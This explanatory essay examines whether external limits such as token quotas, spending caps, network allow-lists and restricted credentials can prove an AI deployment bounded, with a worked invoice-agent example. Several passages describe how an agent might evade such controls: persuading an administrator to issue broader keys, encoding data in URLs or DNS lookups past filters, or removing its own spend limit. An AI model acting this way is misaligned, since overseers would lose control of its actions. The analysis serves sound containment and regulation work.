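# Whether external resource and access limits can satisfy a legal requirement that AI systems be bounded

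## What a bounded-operation requirement asks for

A bounded-operation requirement is a legal duty to specify what an AI system can do and to show that it cannot do more. A company that failed to show this would have no right to release its system or, under stricter versions, to build it. The idea comes from campaigners and researchers who fear AI that humans cannot control. Its main effect is to shift the burden of proof. The company would have to prove the limits of what its system can do, so a regulator would not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

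Suppose a firm wants an AI system to pay its suppliers. The system runs on a fixed allowance of computing, its only network connection is to the bank's payment service, and its key lets it pay only listed suppliers. The software may well be able to write malware, but it has nowhere to send it. Existing proposals do not settle whether these limits make the system bounded for the purposes of the law.

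### Models, deployments and safety cases

A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the software responds to an input. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them and run them in many settings. A deployment is one model running in one setting, with its tools, data, credentials, users and limits. The payment system is one deployment, and the same model might also be summarising patient notes in a hospital under different restrictions. The developer trains and supplies the model, and the deployer puts it to use and usually configures its surroundings. These are often two companies, which is a problem for a law that requires one of them to prove something about the model and its surroundings together.

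An external limit is a restriction that the infrastructure around a model enforces, whatever the model outputs. The main examples are a compute quota, which limits the processing a system may use in a given period; a spending cap, which limits the money it may spend on computing and paid services; network isolation, which blocks all network destinations except those expressly allowed; and a restricted credential, which is a key that permits only named actions on named resources.

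An intrinsic bound is a limit on what the model itself can do. It applies wherever the model runs, so a model that never learned chemistry can't do it on a stolen server any more than it can in the developer's data centre.

A designer can combine intrinsic bounds with external limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a developer might set an intrinsic bound by narrowing a system's intelligence, either by training it on a limited dataset for one task or by distilling it from a generalist model (training a smaller model to reproduce part of what a larger one does). The developer can also restrict the system's affordances, the actions open to it, to a task such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot, which is usually an external limit.

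A company would make its showing in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives it four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Scope, which matters most here, is the range of conditions under which the case holds. It can include an expiry date and a list of later changes that would require a new case. The paper also describes a difficulty peculiar to the most capable general-purpose systems, which is that people use them for open-ended purposes, so the scope tends to be broad and nobody can go through every possible risk scenario one by one. Much of the appeal of external limits is that a deployment with few connections has fewer scenarios to go through.

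A safety case can rest on either kind of limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides claims about limited capability into control-based and intrinsic ones. Control-based claims depend on design choices, such as disabling tools or the network. A typical one is that a system cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints. Intrinsic claims depend on the system's assumed inability or its tendency to refuse. But a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so a record of refusals does not by itself establish an intrinsic bound.

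### "No unbounded AIs"

The demand that AI be bounded to be lawful goes back to October 2024, when Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced *A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. The first of the plan's three phases consists of laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. It would set four safety conditions: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a cap on general intelligence below the superhuman level. National regulators would allow a deployment only if it had a valid safety case. One commenter on the announcement wanted to drop the condition about AIs improving AIs but was happier with the other three, including the one on unbounded AIs.

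ControlAI later turned the plan into short briefs for legislators, which state the condition in language close to that of a statute. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the version not written for a particular country, would bar anyone from developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case, which it describes as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The stated purpose is to keep AI systems predictable and controllable.

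ControlAI's version for the United States says that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made" about its capabilities of concern. Read literally, this permits only systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case. The wording is plainly a mistake, since the same sentence goes on to mention keeping AIs predictable and controllable, but a legislator who copied it into a bill would enact the opposite of what ControlAI wants. The country-agnostic wording is therefore the better one to work from.

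Under that wording, an AI is unbounded when a certain argument is missing, so boundedness depends partly on what somebody can justify. Two identical systems could differ in legal status because only one developer had done the work of justifying its system. The argument need only show that the AI *won't use* the capabilities of concern, not that it lacks them. A developer could therefore argue that the model lacks those capabilities, that it has them but its surroundings give it no way to exercise them, or that it has them but is reliably disposed not to use them.

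Other parts of the brief support different readings. It lists "No Unbounded AIs" among prohibited *capabilities*, which suggests a property of the model. The ban covers development as well as deployment, and during training the only external limits on a model are those the developer has put in place, not a customer's quotas or credentials. Under the neighbouring prohibition on "environmental breakout", systems "must not be able to escape their designated environments", whereas the American version requires only that they not escape. A system could be unable to escape because it lacks the capability or because its containment is strong.

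The licensing scheme around the prohibitions also leaves open whether external limits count. ControlAI proposes a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training), a compute licence for data centres that run faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, and an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model. The application licence is more closely tied to deployment than the training licence, which attaches to the model. In the American version, applicants would have to declare the purposes and sectors in which they mean to use the model, which seems to allow a system to be judged in its setting. However, approval would be automatic for an application substantially similar to one already licensed, provided it brought no significant upgrade in capability, and the briefs do not say whether a new network connection or a wider credential counts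 as an upgrade. The prohibitions would also bind models below the thresholds. In the country-agnostic version, a developer who broke them could lose its licences, see its systems deleted and face criminal prosecution, so a company would want to know in advance whether a well-configured firewall satisfies the requirement.

### Bounded AI as a design goal

A fuller definition came from Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, in early 2025. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz proposes Bounded AI, which developers could build instead of systems with open-ended powers. Such a system may have effects large enough to bring many of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, but "those large effects are confined to a chosen domain of application", and inside that domain they obey constraints that prevent serious damage. An AI system is unbounded if its capabilities have no "justified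 upper bounds that would exclude its ability to cause catastrophic outcomes". Like ControlAI's wording, this definition depends on what people can justify.

Mateusz makes the definition more exact with a two-by-two grid. It covers how far a system's effects are bounded and how far human operators can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. These four entries make up the system's "spec". A system counts as a Bounded AI if its spec is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. When the possible effects are larger, or their extent is less certain, there must be stronger assurance that someone can stop the system in time. The bounds should also be tighter outside the domain, where people generally have less control. All this depends on understanding the domain well, so Mateusz rules out some dangerous and poorly understood domains, such as the automation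 of AI safety research as a whole.

The spec applies to the whole system, which in this account may include several models, the software that lets them act as agents, filters on their outputs and a procedure for human oversight. Mateusz says that the capabilities of this joint system determine the effects that matter. Adding agent software can expand what a model does, and monitoring its reasoning can reduce it. This supports counting external limits as bounds, but Mateusz adds that such measures work only on a model too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them, and that designers must match the measures to limits on capability.

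One of the post's examples combines external limits with limits on the model's own capabilities. In it, a laboratory assistant searches the scientific literature for drug candidates and tests them in vitro or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. One external limit is a check on every proposed experiment by a trustworthy outside party, either a person or an automated system that is not itself AI. The model must also lack certain capabilities, including a good grasp of human psychology, which would help it persuade people, and the computer engineering skills it would need to copy itself elsewhere. The post does not say how far one kind of limit could make up for a shortage of the other, which a legislator would need to know.

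More recent work includes outside limits in the definition itself. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) defines a bounded agent as one "whose information, architecture, resources, or affordances limit its ability to optimise its objective". Architecture is part of the model, but resources and affordances can be limited from outside, so a compute quota could make an agent bounded under this definition. However, the definition describes a kind of design, and an agent that met it could still do a great deal of harm. A statute that borrowed it would also need to specify how tight the bounds must be.

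### Whether any law contains the requirement

No enacted law appears to impose a bounded-operation requirement, though a comparable duty may exist somewhere under another name. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not require providers to prove an upper limit on what their systems can do. ControlAI, an advocacy group, goes too far when it claims that national legislation lacks binding, enforceable rules for the risks of advanced AI and that the sector remains unregulated.

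The closest legislative example may be SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that an early version called for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". This wording suggests a requirement on the model itself more strongly than anything in ControlAI's briefs does. *Safety Cases* calls such requirements nebulous because they don't specify what evidence would meet them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

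AI companies have since proposed their own schemes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts a proposal from OpenAI, whose evaluator could not block a deployment, with one from Anthropic, which models testing on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail. Anthropic's proposal is stronger, but a power to stop systems that fail tests is not the same as a duty to show a bound, because a system can pass every test the evaluator runs and still be able to do something nobody tested.

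### The argument for external limits

Because there is no statute to interpret, the question is what a legislature should accept as proof that an AI system is bounded. The argument for accepting external limits as proof has five premises.

1. The law is concerned with what a deployed system can do.
2. Every harmful effect needs compute, money, network access or credentials, so limiting these limits the harm.
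3. The limits are in force as specified.
4. They stay in force as the deployment changes.
5. The model cannot defeat them.

The conclusion is that a system so limited is bounded.

Applied to the payment system, the argument has five premises. The law applies to what this system can do in this firm, regardless of what the same weights might do elsewhere (premise 1). To cause harm, the system would have to compute, buy something, reach something over a network or use a key, and the firm limits each of these (premise 2). The settings on the firm's servers match those in its safety case (premise 3). They will still be in place next spring, when someone in accounts asks for the system to read email as well (premise 4). The system cannot find a flaw in the payment service or persuade an administrator to give it a key with more access (premise 5).

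The argument is logically valid only if "limits the harm" in premise 2 means that the harm stays below the ceiling the law sets, not merely that there is less harm than there would otherwise have been. On that reading, the conclusion must be true if all five premises are, so the dispute is about which premises are true.

The premises call for different sorts of evidence. Legislators decide what the law is concerned with, and courts interpret it. Whether all harm passes through those four channels is a general question about how harm happens, so one answer should serve for every deployment. The remaining three premises are about a particular installation, so a bounded-operation requirement obliges each company to *show* that they hold for its own system. A company that has sound limits but cannot show that they are sound has not met the duty. A false premise does not prove that a system is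 unbounded, since another argument, perhaps one from an intrinsic bound, might still show that it is bounded.

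## How quotas, spending caps, network isolation and restricted credentials work

Whether a limit is in force, stays in force and holds against the model depends on the machinery that enforces it. That machinery is easiest to follow with a definite example, so take a fuller version of the payment system: an AI agent that processes a firm's supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order and releases the payment. The model runs on its developer's servers. The firm runs the surrounding software, which sends the invoices to the model and carries out the steps the model chooses. The agent has four limits:

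- a quota on the tokens it may send to the model and receive from it
- a computing budget of $500 a day, which covers the model and the servers the firm rents
- three allowed hosts (a host is a machine or service that others can reach over a network): the developer's model service, the firm's accounting system and the bank's payment service
- a credential that can release at most 40 payments a day, of at most $10,000 each, to suppliers on the firm's list

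The computing budget does not limit payments, so the agent could pay out $400,000 from the firm's account on a day when it used only a few dollars of computing.

A hard limit stops the action, while a soft limit lets it go ahead and alerts somebody, so a soft limit bounds the system only if that person acts on the alert in time. Providers use words like "budget" and "limit" for both, so one has to read a tool's documentation to find out which kind it is.

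### Token quotas

A token here is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Model providers measure use by counting input and output tokens. Because this count roughly tracks the processing involved, a token quota is a form of compute quota. The provider's servers keep the count and reject further requests once the customer has used up its allowance.

Quotas usually limit use per minute. KodeKloud, a company that trains cloud engineers, describes the quotas on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as immediate and always on. They cap requests and tokens per minute and return an error to anyone who exceeds them. These limits are hard, but they can't cap a month's total spending. An agent that gets such an error normally waits and tries again, so the quota limits its speed. At 100,000 tokens a minute, an agent that never stopped could still use 144 million tokens in a day. A quota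 that suits a busy office may also allow a single agent very heavy use. According to HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, one engineer running a coding agent in a loop can use more tokens in a few hours than a team does in a week.

The provider can count the input before the model starts, but cannot know the output's length until the model has produced it. To ensure that a quota is never exceeded, the provider therefore has to set aside enough of it for the longest output the request allows.

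The provider sets the quota, and the customer's administrator can usually ask for a higher one. If the firm ran the model on its own machines, the operating system or the scheduler (the software that assigns work to machines) would enforce the quota instead, by limiting processor time, memory or the number of chips. An employee could then raise it without asking anyone outside the firm.

### Spending caps

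Most of the tools that cloud providers call budgets are soft limits, which send alerts but don't stop spending. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets for Azure, its cloud service, says that passing a threshold doesn't affect resources or stop consumption. The alert can also arrive about two days after the charge, because cost data typically arrive 8 to 24 hours after use, Azure compares them with the budget every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. AWS Budgets is somewhat quicker, updating up to three times a day, typically at intervals of 8 to 12 hours, but AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before it sends any notice.

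Customers can set these alerts to trigger restrictions. On AWS, a "budget action" can apply a policy that forbids a user or role to start new machines, or it can stop particular machines that are already running. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains that the customer chooses whether the action runs automatically or waits for a person to approve it. Stopping a machine doesn't work if it belongs to a group under automatic scaling, because the scaling service restarts it or launches a replacement. For this case, AWS advises adding a second action that removes the permissions the group relies on.

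Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* describes a similar arrangement for Azure that stops optional virtual machines at 80% of the budget and all virtual machines at 100%. The budget triggers an alert group, which starts a small workflow that runs a script to stop the machines. If any of these steps fails, the machines keep running.

In Google's more drastic version, the customer installs a function that disconnects the project from its billing account, which ends every Google Cloud service in the project. Even so, Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* says the method doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within the budget, because the notification arrives after the cost is incurred. The function also needs permission to change billing, and the sample script makes it an administrator of the whole billing account. One of the code samples only simulates the shutdown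 until the developer changes a setting.

Some newer tools are hard limits from the start. Google Cloud's spend caps, available in public preview, avoid part of the delay by using estimated costs at list prices. When the estimate passes the cap, Google pauses new use of the service. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one project and one of four eligible services, including Google's Gemini models. Enforcement isn't instantaneous, requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for any excess. Anyone with the right billing permission can lift the cap manually, and it then won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount.

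AWS has a spend limit that pauses a whole project and stops its resources, but it has so far been offered to only a limited number of customers. Only the project's owners can manage the limit, and any owner can remove it at any time. Azure has had a spending limit for longer, and it disables the customer's services for the rest of the billing period. According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, it is available for subscriptions that come with credit, such as free trials, but not for pay-as-you-go or commitment plans, so a firm paying for its computing in the ordinary way can't use it.

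None of these gives the invoice agent a hard limit of $500 a day. The Google and AWS caps are monthly, and the equivalent for a 30-day month is $15,000, all of which a faulty agent could spend on the first morning. AWS also doesn't let a customer set a limit below $20 or a conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is greater, because it doesn't want normal variation to shut projects down. This minimum is sensible for a tool meant to prevent surprise bills, but it might prevent a firm from setting a tight bound.

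The firm would probably have to build the daily budget itself. It could put a gateway between the agent and every service that charges for computing. The gateway would calculate the most each request could cost, add this to the day's total, and reject any request that would take the total past $500. *Amazon Braket Introduces Spending Limits for Quantum Processing Units*, by Trenev, Dwivedi and Mohammad, describes a similar limit on AWS's quantum computing service. That limit keeps a running total for each device and rejects tasks that would exceed the maximum. For language models, guidance on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help site for AWS users, recommends pairing each budget with a further control, since alerts alone do not stop spending. Billing delays would not affect the gateway because it checks requests before money is spent, but its prices must be correct and every paid request must pass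 through it.

### Network isolation

Network isolation checks the destination of each attempted connection against a list, without keeping a running total. A firewall, or a proxy that forwards the agent's traffic, does the checking. Under a default-deny rule, it blocks everything not on the list, so nobody has to think of all the harmful destinations in advance. The firewall usually logs blocked attempts. A network administrator maintains the allow-list, which has three entries for the invoice agent.

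How much traffic an allowlist entry permits depends on the filter. A firewall that filters by IP address permits every service at that address, and cloud providers often put many customers' services behind the same addresses. A proxy that filters by host name is more precise. DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses, need their own rule because a program can encode data in the names it looks up. The lookup carries that data to whoever runs the domain, even if the firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

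A harder problem is that the allowed hosts have connections of their own. Suppose the developer's model service offers a web search that runs on the developer's servers. If someone switches it on, the agent can read pages from across the internet while the firm's firewall records only permitted traffic to the developer. Similarly, if the accounting system can email suppliers, the agent can send messages to people outside the firm without connecting to a mail server.

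In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) pointed out that networked computers accepted each other's communications on the questionable assumption that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one of them might compromise them all. Anderson adds in the second volume that the interaction between linked computers is apparently safe, which masks the danger.

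Each allowed host extends what the agent can affect by whatever that host will do at the agent's request. A bank may have links to thousands of other banks, but if it accepts only payment instructions from the agent, the connection adds only the ability to make payments. A server that runs any code the agent sends it would add every address the server can reach. So a list of three allowed hosts doesn't show that the agent can affect only those three. A safety case that relied on the list would also have to describe what each host does on request, and do the same for any further hosts those hosts contact.

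### Restricted credentials

The firewall controls whether the agent can reach the bank, and the credential determines what the bank will do for it. Computer scientists have long called this kind of credential a *capability*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter has authority to use the thing it names. Because the credential authorizes whoever presents it, a stranger can use one the agent leaks on the same terms, unless the bank also checks where the request comes from.

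The rule for issuing credentials is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and release payments, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details. If its key to the accounting system allowed either, the restriction to listed suppliers would give little protection, because someone who wrote a convincing false invoice might get the agent to add a new payee and pay it.

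Many systems also replace permanent keys with credentials that expire. The agent's software receives an access token (unrelated to the tokens that measure text) that works for perhaps fifteen minutes, then must request another from an issuing service. A thief who copies the token has only a few minutes to use it, and the firm can cut the agent off by setting the issuing service to stop renewals. Expiry restricts the agent itself much less, because the agent can keep renewing its token for as long as the firm lets it run.

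The bank can check the $10,000 ceiling by looking at a single request, and the ceiling can be written into the token. The limit of 40 payments a day requires a running count, kept somewhere the agent can't reset it, most obviously in the bank's payment service. The count should be tied to the agent or the account. If it were tied to the token, a new token every fifteen minutes would bring a new allowance of 40 payments, or 3,840 a day. The bank then refuses the day's forty-first payment, and only someone with authority over the firm's account can raise the limit.

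### The reference monitor

The classic test of an enforcement mechanism also comes from Anderson's study. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study's panel assumed that one of them might write programs to take control of it. The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

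Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter it could remove the restrictions.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

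The study shows how a real system failed. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to use a disk or a printer, the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself could not serve as the mechanism either. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

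An allowed host is in much the same position as GCOS III, because it acts for the agent where the firm's firewall no longer checks anything. Network isolation can meet the second requirement for the agent's direct connections if all the agent's traffic goes through the firewall. But anything an allowed host does afterwards must be checked at that host.

Cloud budgets fail the second requirement more plainly, because they compare total spending with a threshold some time after the money is spent and don't check each request when the agent makes it. Google's caps shorten this delay but don't remove it. A gateway can do better if it alone holds the keys to the paid services, so that the agent can buy computing only through it. The token quota covers every request made through the firm's account with the developer, but a second account would have its own quota. The payment limits have the same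 weakness, because a different key or an employee's open banking session would let the agent make payments that don't count toward its limit of 40.

Whether an agent can tamper with these limits depends mostly on who holds administrative rights. The agent can't rewrite the software at the bank or the developer, but it doesn't need to if its account can change the settings. An agent with a project owner's permissions on AWS could remove its own spend limit. The gateway and the firewall are easier for the agent to reach, so they should run on machines where it has no rights, and it should hold no key that can alter them.

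Smallness is the hardest requirement for the firm to meet. Three firewall rules and a program that adds up prices are easy to examine, but the operating systems underneath them are many times larger than GCOS III. The developer's quota and the bank's payment limits are parts of other companies' large systems, which the firm can't inspect. It could hire people to attack the whole arrangement, but Anderson doubted how much such tests prove. A successful attack reveals one flaw when there may be others, and the system's security remains unknown if the attackers fail.

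## Bounding a deployment and bounding a model

"This AI is bounded" can be a claim about a deployed system or about the model itself, wherever it runs. Premise 1 of the argument for external limits is that the law covers what a deployed system can do. If that is right, the firm with the invoice agent only has to prove facts about its own servers, its bank account and the services it connects to. Proof about the firm's firewall cannot be enough if the law also covers what the same weights could do elsewhere.

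### Two claims

Let E(M, D) be the set of effects model M can produce in deployment D, and let B be the set of effects the law permits.

- The deployment claim is that E(M, D) ⊆ B for one stated deployment D. In words, every effect the model can produce in that deployment is a permitted one.
- The model claim is that E(M, D) ⊆ B for every deployment D in a stated class C.

What a system "can produce" depends on which of its capabilities count. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the resources and opportunities it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those to get more. Its absolute capabilities are what it could do given any resources at all. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers,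 but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator, so the addition is reachable.

E(M, D) has to mean reachable capabilities, or the deployment claim would be too easy to make. The invoice agent's key does not let it add a supplier. But if the agent can message the administrator who issues its keys and persuade them to issue one with broader permissions, then paying a new supplier belongs in E(M, D).

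The strength of the model claim depends on the class C. If C contains only one deployment, the two claims are the same. If C contains every deployment anyone could build, almost no model satisfies the claim, because somebody could wire a spam filter's output to the valves of a chemical plant. A legislator who wanted to require the model claim would have to specify which deployments C includes.

External limits cannot support the model claim, because an external limit is part of D. If the firm's only evidence that the invoice agent stays within B is its quota, budget, firewall and credential, that evidence gives no reason to think that the model would stay within B in the same deployment without them. So if C includes that deployment, the firm has not shown the model claim.

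One could define C as all deployments that include the limits. External limits can support a claim about that class, and such a claim is sometimes useful. For example, a developer that filters every request to its servers applies the same limit to all its customers. But each customer would still have to show that its own system belongs to the class, which amounts to making the deployment claim.

An external limit applies whatever the model outputs, so the firm could replace the model without undermining the argument that the system is bounded, provided the new model was no better at getting around the limit. If the bound is intrinsic to the model, the firm could instead keep the model and change its surroundings.

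### Inability, control and the joint system

*Safety Cases* draws nearly the same distinction. An inability argument is that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome "in any realistic setting", including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, just as an infant who can't yet walk won't steal a diamond wherever you put it. A control argument holds only "given existing control measures", just as a robber won't steal the diamond if he is in jail.

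To make an inability argument, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists the ways that users or the system itself could cause disaster if nothing restricted them. It then designs safe proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about developing bioweapons. A model that fails these tasks should be unable to carry out the real plan. The developer then fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and checks that it still fails. A control argument uses similar tests to check whether users or the model can get past the restrictions.

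*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, written mostly by researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, further divides control-based claims into those about physical actions, access to networks and data, the use of tools, and the kinds of input and output a system handles. In its taxonomy, intrinsic claims concern the system's knowledge or its goals. A claim about refusals is intrinsic if training produces the refusal, but control-based if a filter or other surrounding software does. A user would see the same refusal either way, so a regulator would need to know how the developer built the system to classify the claim.

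The taxonomy's standard for intrinsic claims is too low, however. In its model intrinsic argument, the claim is that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the evidence is that training makes the system refuse across tested scenarios. But modifying the model may remove the refusals, so tests of the unmodified model don't support such a broad claim. One of the sample claims about knowledge is that a system cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base. The retrieval part may be true only because the surrounding software connects the model to a single database, which would make it an external limit.

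Both works add to the control argument the premise that nobody will steal the weights. The CSIRO taxonomy also adds the premise that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities. The deployment claim doesn't need the premise about theft, since stealing the weights from the developer doesn't change the firm's firewall. Both works include it to support the conclusion that the AI is safe, which a control argument can establish only if no uncontrolled copies exist.

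*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries within a single deployment. The expressiveness boundary contains every effect the system could produce with the tools and services it can reach, and the governance boundary contains every effect the owner's rules and checks cover. Different people usually draw these, so the boundaries rarely match. As a result, the system can do some things that nobody checks, and the owner maintains checks on things the system can't do, which McCann calls theatre.

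In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter inspects its outgoing email. The agent queries the database for sensitive data, encodes the data in a web address and opens that address in the browser. The filter can't stop this because the data never passes through email. An agent can combine each new tool with the existing ones in many sequences, so the expressiveness boundary can grow much faster than the number of tools. Even if checks cover 99% of pathways, an agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of using an unchecked pathway, has a 63% chance of using at least one. An agent looking for unchecked pathways would presumably have a higher chance.

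McCann proposes that the agent's code only issue requests, and that a single checkpoint carry out or refuse each one. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor always be invoked. McCann defends this design with Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on approving an agent's code in advance, but it doesn't prevent checking each request as it arrives, because the checkpoint doesn't have to predict what the code will do.

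Full coverage alone does not prove the deployment claim. As McCann concedes, a system can enforce a bad policy perfectly. A checkpoint that approved every payment, for example, would have full coverage but block nothing. To show that E(M, D) lies within B, the firm must also show that the checkpoint refuses everything outside B. If someone moves the model to another deployment with different tools, both boundaries have to be redrawn.

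The Bounded AI proposal treats capabilities as belonging to the joint system, which fits this notation because E has no value without both M and D. The model therefore has no single level of capability that a regulator could measure. This favours the deployment claim, but even a case based on the joint system needs some evidence that the model is too weak to get around its restrictions.

### Four copies of the invoice model

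Suppose a thief copies the weights from the developer's servers and runs them on rented machines. The quota, the budget, the firewall and the bank's limits still constrain the firm's own agent, so the firm's claim about its deployment remains true, but nothing in its safety case applies to the thief's copy. The firm could not have prevented the theft, because the weights were never on its premises. Sharkey and colleagues want the weights of highly capable systems tracked so that someone knows where every copy is and that it is secure, which would be the developer's job.

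A developer may also publish the weights deliberately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that this lets others adapt the model as well as run it. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of use, cut off abusers and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Without the developer's knowledge, the new holder can remove safety mechanisms, put the model in an agent with tools and pass it on. A developer legally required to show a bound before publishing has no particular deployment to make a claim about, so it needs the model claim.

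A firm that downloads the published weights can run them behind its own firewall and claim that its deployment is bounded. That claim may be easier to make than before, because the firm no longer depends on a developer's servers that it can't inspect.

Even a decision about publishing a model may depend on conditions around the world as well as on the model's capability. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if, for example, people have better access to substitutes for one of them, or defences against its misuse reach further.

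In a more ordinary case, the developer serves the same model to a second firm, which wants its agent to find new suppliers as well as pay them. That firm gives the agent access to the open web, permission to add payees and no daily limit on payments. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the system's absolute capabilities are unchanged, but its contextual and reachable capabilities have grown. The instructions a firm writes for the model can matter as much as the permissions it grants. A model with no skill in cyberattacks may gain some if its system prompt includes the manual for attack software.

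The first firm's safety case doesn't cover the second firm, and the developer can't supply the missing case. The developer can set a quota and filter requests, but it doesn't decide what the second firm's bank will let the agent do. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every proposal to give a system more resources or opportunities to act. That would cover the second firm, but it would require a separate showing for each customer.

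External limits work better for a fine-tuned copy than in the other cases. Suppose the first firm trains the model further on its own past invoices and redeploys it behind the same limits. This changes M but not D. Because the limits apply whatever the model outputs, the deployment claim still holds unless the extra training has made the model better at evading them. An intrinsic bound might no longer hold, since fine-tuning can teach a model things it didn't know.

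Strictly speaking, the fine-tuned copy is a different model, so a claim about the original doesn't cover it. A developer could widen the claim to cover every copy that someone could make from M with a stated amount of further training. The tests in *Safety Cases* are evidence for this kind of claim, because the developer fine-tunes the model on the worrying tasks before concluding that it can't do them. *Safety Cases* also calls for a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by trying the model on easier versions of the tasks. Without that margin, better agent software developed after release could enable the model to do the original tasks.

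### Which claim a law should require

The best argument for premise 1 is that harm always comes from some deployment. Weights in cold storage do nothing, and a stolen copy is harmless until the thief runs it, which is also a deployment. Safety engineers have long worked on this basis. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it needs limits on the force it uses on frail people, whereas in a factory the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. A full list of the robot's safeguards therefore can't be written without knowing where it will be used.

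Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the same reasoning to misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by the page or attachment it leads to, which may never appear in the model's input. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to build a model that refused to write emails. For harms of this size, the model claim is false of any useful model, so it is worth demanding only when B excludes extreme outcomes and nothing else.

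The model claim is also hard to prove. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", independently of any particular vehicle. This is about as close as traditional engineering comes to a model claim. McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult in practice, because the engineers must consider every way that someone might use the part. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could be installed in several arrangements, such as driving each wheel separately or driving both rear wheels together through the axle. Analysing all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

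Google DeepMind ran into this problem with a safety case arguing that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a counter-case in which reviewers objected that DeepMind had left the boundaries of the evaluated system unclear, including what tools and accumulated context the model might have in use. They also objected that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim was that dangerous capabilities were absent. In the reviewers' view, tests of this kind cannot by themselves give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

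However, a rule about one deployment does not cover the next. A defender of premise 1 can reply that everyone who runs a model must show that E(M, D) lies within B for their own deployment. If everyone complies, the model is bounded in every deployment that exists, and nobody needs the model claim. This seems right for those who comply, but it leaves out people who never apply, such as the thief and the anonymous downloader. If the worst they can do is send fraudulent invoices, police and courts can deal with them afterwards. If one deployment could cause a catastrophe, a rule that works only on applicants is not enough. The disagreement over premise 1 therefore depends largely on how much harm a single unlicensed copy could do.

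Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not settle that question. It is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other failures. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. That is sensible, but legislators would still have to work out which measures belong where.

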